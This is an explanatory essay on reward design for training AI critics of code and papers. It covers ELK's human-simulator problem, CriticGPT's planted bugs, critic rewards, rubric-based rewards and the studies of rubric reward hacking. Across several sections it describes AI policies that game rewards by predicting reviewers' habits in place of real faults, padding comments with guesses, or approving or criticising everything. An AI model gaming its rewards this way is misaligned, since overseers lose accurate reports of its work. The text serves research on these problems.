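The two reporters answer differently if someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is there. If the training data include such a case, the person who labeled it was probably fooled, so the human simulator scores better. If the data include no such cases, the two reporters score equally, and the labels don't determine which one training produces.

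A reviewing policy can likewise learn either to report the faults it detects or to predict which ones a reviewer would mention. These differ more often than in the vault example, because a reviewer who makes no mistake can still choose to mention something else. Christiano and colleagues point out that when a model learns to predict human answers, "any arbitrariness in human answers" gives the human simulator an advantage.

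They suggest penalising an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative. Under that rule, a policy that reported the ignored decoding failure would not be penalised just because the reviewer had written about the declaration instead. But someone would have to judge the comment itself, which a similarity reward avoids. They also suggest using labellers who make different mistakes and having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong.

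Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case, rejecting a training method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, so their report isn't evidence that any existing review model is a human simulator. Even a reward that favours simulation doesn't guarantee it. Training strengthens whatever calculations produced the rewarded comments, and if those calculations mostly detect real faults, the model may also report some faults that reviewers would miss.

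Rewarding a side effect of honesty may not make a model honest. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations that fit what a person saw. Similarly, a reward for variety in review comments could produce random complaints.

Planted flaws, described earlier as a test for gaming, can also help to tell the two kinds of policy apart if they are flaws that reviewers usually overlook. A policy that only predicts reviewers' comments would not mention them. But leaving out a planted flaw doesn't prove that a policy is only predicting reviewers, since it may have failed to detect the flaw.

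### Do reviewers' errors average out?

Training uses many thousands of comments, so individual mistakes cancel out if they follow no pattern. Suppose 36 per cent of the reference comments on a certain kind of code are irrelevant, each in a different way, and the rest all name the real problem. Naming that problem still earns an average reward of 0.64, far more than any other comment would, because no single comment can match many of the irrelevant ones.

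Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. In 56 of the 383 comments that Centellas-Claros and colleagues examined (15 per cent), the reviewer asked for clarification without suggesting a change. If one stock question matched all these comments, a model that asked it on every code change would earn an average of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for naming a specific problem that had a one-in-ten chance of matching. A strict comparison would match fewer of the comments because they concern different things, but an encoder might rate the stock question as highly similar to all of them.

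The filtering experiment suggests that the noise in review comments has a pattern. The model improved when GPT-3.5 chose which comments to remove, but hardly changed when the researchers removed the same number at random. If the noise had averaged out over the 117,739 examples, removing it should have made little difference.

The faults that reviewers overlook also follow a pattern, because some kinds are hard for anyone to see. The company that Lu and colleagues studied attributed 30 per cent of its most severe incidents in 2022, each with losses above $350,000, to low-level faults that got through inadequate reviews. If reviewers rarely notice a kind of fault, collecting more of their comments won't teach a policy to mention it.

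### Does predicting good reviewers require finding real problems?

Another reply is that reviewers are usually right, so a policy can't predict their comments well without finding real problems. Some evidence supports this. In the stricter study, about half of the comments (199 of 383) asked for a change that a model could infer from the excerpt. And when Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of other papers, the overlap almost disappeared, so matching reviewers at this level of detail requires reading the work. But GPT-4 was not trained on a similarity reward, and Li and colleagues give "This method should be private" as an example of the routine comments that make reviewing learnable. A policy can predict many such remarks from simple patterns in the code.

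The older review models that found at most one of Lu and colleagues' 45 costly faults had all been trained on reviewers' comments. Human reviewers had missed these faults, so a model that correctly predicted their comments would have missed them too. But the models may also have failed because they were trained on short excerpts, and the test doesn't show how well they would find the faults that reviewers do catch.

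Comments from better reviewers may make better references. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes training methods that treat a reviewer's past experience of writing and reviewing code as a sign of quality. A model trained to predict experienced reviewers' comments should learn to raise more of the problems they notice. It would still learn their habits, and it would gain nothing by reporting problems they overlook.

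### Several reviewers for each piece of work

A developer can also compare the policy's comment with several reviewers' comments and combine the scores. Averaging them makes the reward depend less on which reviewers were chosen, but a point that 20 per cent of reviewers would raise still earns 0.20 on average. Taking the best match gives full credit if any of the reviewers raised the point.

The table shows the average reward for the best match with a perfect comparison, if reviewers work independently and each makes one comment:

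| Policy's comment | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request that 40% would make | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Real bug that 20% would report | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Mistaken objection that 5% would make | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Real bug that 1% would report | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The common request earns twice as much reward as the bug that a fifth of reviewers would report when there is one reviewer, but only about 1.4 times as much when there are five. Even with five, the bug that almost everyone overlooks still earns almost nothing, less than the mistaken objection. Having more references also makes a mistake more likely to match one of them.

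Scientific papers often have several reviews already, and the low overlap between them suggests that adding a second review would let a model earn credit for many points that the first left out. For code, Li and colleagues kept only the earliest comment on each set of lines, but a developer could recover any later ones from GitHub. Those comments wouldn't be independent, because reviewers can read what their colleagues wrote and have little reason to repeat it. They are therefore more useful for crediting additional points than for measuring how many reviewers would have made the same point.

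## Can the reward depend on whether the comment is right or useful?

If the reward comes only from reviewers' comments, a policy gets no credit for finding a fault they missed. Developers have tried planting faults for the policy to find, testing whether a comment helps another model improve the work, checking comments with programs or against lists of criteria, and asking people to grade the comments. Most of these methods can reward a correct comment that no reviewer made, but a policy can game them too.

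### Faults planted on purpose

If a developer plants a flaw in the code, the training data no longer depend on a reviewer finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI used planted flaws both to train and to test CriticGPT.

Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. In the paper's example, a function that should create several separate lists creates several references to one list, so changing one changes them all. OpenAI asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic model missed in at least one of three attempts.

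The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented problems or nitpicks, and on how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT on those predictions. The reward was therefore based on people's opinions of the critiques, and the inserted bug gave those people a specific error to look for.

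CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Raters preferred model critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time on inserted bugs, and 63 per cent on ChatGPT's own errors. The second test was easier for people because it used only errors that a person had already found.

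CriticGPT also found problems that people had missed. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 per cent of cases. Second raters without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The two groups differ because the first contains only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. About three quarters of its criticisms did not lead to a much lower rating.

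CriticGPT invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch the planted bug and to include an invented one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

A reward that only checked for the planted bug would encourage long lists of guesses. A policy could also learn to recognise contractors' edits instead of learning what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with size, so a large policy might learn to recognise the edits.

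Some later projects avoid planting faults by using tasks with known answers. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards a model for correct critiques as well as correct programs. Its four-billion-parameter version scored 59.0 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a model trained only to write programs. Training on critiques alone gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither result shows how well the model reviews, because the benchmark tests programming.

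### Comments that lead to a better answer

CoRAL's repair reward is higher for comments that help a second model reproduce the programmer's revision. In mathematics, a program can check whether the revised answer is correct, so the reward needs no human revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train a critic, while the actor, the model that answers the questions, stays unchanged. The critic judges the actor's answer and comments on it, and the actor then tries again.

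The obvious reward is 1 if the actor's second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Xi and colleagues also tried a reward that favours corrections. It is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 when a right answer stays right, and 0 when the second answer is wrong.

A made-up example shows why neither reward is enough. Suppose 70 per cent of first answers are right, and the actor keeps any answer that the critic approves. Criticism fixes 40 per cent of wrong answers but spoils 30 per cent of right ones. The average rewards are:

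| What the critic does | Reward for a right second answer | Reward favouring corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Criticises every answer | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 0.82 | 0.26 |

A critic earns the most under either reward by telling right answers from wrong ones. But it can earn roughly 85 per cent as much without doing so, by approving every answer under the first reward or criticising every answer under the second.

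The experiments showed the same two tendencies. Critics trained on the first reward became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. Critics trained on the second corrected more errors but also led the actor to abandon more right answers. Both got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. A third reward, the change in correctness from the first answer to the second, also made critics cautious, as expected, since for any given first answer it differs from the first reward only by a constant.

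Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. The first rewards the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. The second rewards a right second answer, plus 0.2 for a correct judgement, with a KL penalty for moving away from the critic produced by the first stage. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

| Critic | Second answer right | Critic's judgement right |
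|---|---|---|
| None (first answer only) | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Trained on the actor's results (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Trained in two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Since only 36.9 per cent of first answers were right, a critic that called every answer wrong would judge correctly 63.1 per cent of the time. The critic trained on the actor's results beat that figure by only six points. Removing the judgement reward and the KL penalty from the second stage reduced the share of correct judgements to 77.7 per cent and the share of correct second answers to 47.3 per cent.

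This method needs no human critiques, and it rewards any comment that leads to a right answer. In code review, automatic tests could replace the known answers, but they would not cover everything that reviewers care about. In the running example, moving the declaration out of the loop would probably not change any test result, so the comment suggesting it would earn nothing extra. A comment about the ignored decoding failure would earn more if a test covers that failure.

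The reward also doesn't distinguish explaining an error from supplying the answer. A critic could solve the problem and tell the actor what to write. That might be useful to a programmer who only wants working code, but it wouldn't show that the critic had found the mistake.

### Checks by tools and search records

A program can check some statements in a review without comparing them to human reviewers' comments. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, lists CRScore++ by Kapadnis, Naik and Rose (2025), which, according to its title, trains code reviewers by reinforcement learning with "verifiable tool and AI feedback". Naik also led the earlier work on CRScore, which used code-analysis programs.

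Tool feedback can reward a comment about a fault that every reviewer missed, if the tool detects that kind of fault. It can't confirm that a name is misleading or that a design will be hard to maintain. A policy could also collect rewards by repeating trivial warnings that programmers usually ignore. These limits follow from how code-analysis tools work and are not findings about CRScore++.

For scientific papers, a program can check whether a review's references exist. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained a model to search a database of papers and then write a review. They call their reward "objective" because it doesn't use an LLM judge. One part of the reward still depends on how closely the review resembles a human one, as scored by a model called POLAR-7B. The other parts check the review's sections and length, the number of search steps, whether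 the citations match the reference list, and whether every listed paper appeared in the search results.

The table shows the average of each part on test papers. The resemblance figures come from applying the paper's formula to the average POLAR scores.

| Part of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Sections and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
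| Number of search steps | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| References come from the search results | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 |

Resemblance accounts for only about 7 per cent of the increase, and the two citation checks account for most of the rest. But resemblance probably mattered more as training went on. As in GRPO, a part of the reward has no effect when every output in a group gets full marks on it. Format and search scores reached their maximum within about 100 steps, so after that only resemblance and citations distinguished one review from another.

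The citation checks address the problem that models often invent references. But they only confirm that the model retrieved the paper it cites, so the model could still cite a loosely related paper to support a false criticism. Apart from resemblance to human comments, no part of the reward depends on whether a criticism is correct.

One of the two main evaluation measures also equates resemblance with quality. It uses a second model, Qwen3-Reranker, to judge "how well the candidate review matches the reference". InternReviewer's score rose from 0.79 to 0.90, while GPT-5.2, which had no such training, scored 0.95.

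Su and colleagues justify using resemblance by assuming that human reviews are the "gold standard". Their own human evaluation casts doubt on this. People preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human-written ones in 85 per cent of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained model's in 80 per cent and GPT-5.2's in 90 per cent. If readers prefer most model reviews to human ones, making a model's reviews more like the human ones isn't clearly an improvement. Every reported rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which would fit as few as 20 comparisons per model, so the gain from training could be a single comparison.

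### Rewards from lists of criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, each with a weight. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. For the running example, a rubric might assign a weight of 5 to identifying the misplaced declaration, 3 to asking to move it outside the loop and 2 to giving a correct reason. The reviewer's comment gives no reason, so it would earn 0.8. The reversed request, to move the declaration inside the loop, would still earn 0.5 for identifying it unless the rubric also penalised wrong advice.

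In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an eight-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers. Given a type of weakness, the model states what is wrong with the paper and then suggests a revision. The training data come from public conference reviews and the authors' replies, which often show how to fix a problem the reviewer only pointed out. GPT-5.4 combined the reviews and replies into examples for fine-tuning.

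For each case in the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric after comparing several of the fine-tuned model's attempts with a human reference and one of its own. Ma and colleagues call these rubrics candidate-aware because they cover mistakes the model actually makes. An attempt that breaks one of the rubric's strict rules gets zero reward, which could prevent partial credit for advice like the reversed request.

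Ma and colleagues compared this reward with a single rubric for all cases and with an LLM judge that used no rubric. GPT-5.4 scored the results:

| Training | Claims: accuracy | Claims: overall | Suggestions: actionability | Suggestions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Same rubric for every case | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| LLM judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
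| Candidate-aware rubric | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric did worse than the judge without a rubric, and worse than no reinforcement learning on three of the four scores. So the benefit seems to come from fitting the criteria to each paper, not from having a checklist. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, applied them during training and graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

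Human judgements give the final model weaker support. It won 55.1 per cent of comparisons with GPT-5.1 on claims and 56.8 per cent on suggestions, across 200 cases and counting ties as half a win. The two models were about equal on technical accuracy. In a separate check of 175 cases, 28 per cent of the trained model's outputs contained a technical error, though only 6.3 per cent contained a severe one.

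Embedding similarity would have missed much of the improvement in the suggestions. Their embedding similarity to the reference suggestions fell from 84.10 to 83.89 out of 100 during reinforcement learning, while GPT-5.4's score for their actionability rose by more than 12 points.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the model could decline to comment. They gave it 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness that the paper did not have. The model correctly reported no problem in 78.3 per cent of cases and made an unsupported criticism in the rest. The main training data contained no cases where silence was the right response, and neither did the code review data that Li and colleagues used.

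### How models game rubrics

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because it leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judging the answers. Three stronger models then checked the judge's decisions.

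To measure the judge's errors, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected:

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

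Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weaker judge was therefore false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with that judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the better judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion, and in 35 per cent it only implied what the judge credited. In the remaining 29 per cent, the judge accepted a related but different point, and most of these answers were merely on the right topic. A rubric is supposed to prevent this last error, which is also the main weakness of embedding similarity.

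A better judge did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. On medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers in 85.8 per cent of cases when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers in 78.4 per cent of cases when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

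One possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric for reviews could well have the same imbalance, because it is easier to list the points a good review should make than all the false ones it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test reviews, and models, rather than people, gave the final verdicts.

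They also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the stronger models' scores peaked.

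Other researchers have changed how the reward uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. But if all the criteria have equal weight, this doesn't change a response's average score, so it can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes criteria that a program can verify, and shows the judge only what it needs for each criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds known biases into judges to study how gaming begins, and describes a system for detecting gaming in the policy's outputs.

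### Learning from people's ratings of comments

An expert can grade the policy's own comment instead of writing one for it to imitate. In the running example, an expert who had noticed only the misplaced declaration could read the policy's comment about decoding failures, check the code and give the comment a high rating. A reward model trained on many such ratings can then score new comments without a person or a reference comment.

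CriticGPT's reward model worked this way, and OpenAI's experience shows that the results depend heavily on the raters. Raters agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug in the code. In automatic evaluations by GPT-4, critics trained only on ratings for unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward model worse. Contractors also tended to overrate critiques based on bug descriptions they had written themselves.

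An overall rating also has to balance finding more problems against inventing fewer. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT cautious. Its critiques were more precise, but on ChatGPT's own errors they could be less complete than the ordinary ChatGPT's. OpenAI corrected this after training by searching through 28 samples for each piece of code and choosing the critique with the highest value of:

predicted rating + b × number of comments

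Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted rating of 1.0, while another has five comments and a rating of 0.7. The program chooses the first when b is 0, but the second when b is 0.2, because the totals are then 1.4 and 1.7. A developer can therefore change the balance between rating and number of comments without retraining the model, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best.

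A policy trained on predicted ratings can learn to sound convincing. If experts can't easily check an obscure claim, they may rate a confidently stated mistake highly, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Planted flaws reduce this risk because the expert knows at least one correct answer.

The table compares these rewards with the two that depend directly on a reviewer's comment:

| Reward | Human data needed | Credit for a valid point the reviewer missed | Main weakness |
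|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A reviewer's comment on each piece of work | Little | Favours generic and hedged comments |
| F1 matching of criticisms | A reviewer's critique of each piece of work | None | Leaves room for some padding, and the judge can err |
| Finding a planted flaw | Someone to insert and describe flaws | Only for the planted flaw, unless people also rate the comment | Encourages lists of guesses, and the flaws may be unnatural |
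| Better revision | Known answers or tests, but no comments | Yes, if it changes the result | The critic can approve or criticise everything |
| Tool checks | None for each comment | Yes, if a tool detects the fault | Encourages trivial warnings |
| Rubric | Usually a reference for writing the criteria | Only if a criterion covers it | Lenient judges and missing criteria |
| Learned ratings | Many graded comments | Yes, if the expert can confirm it | Convincing mistakes |
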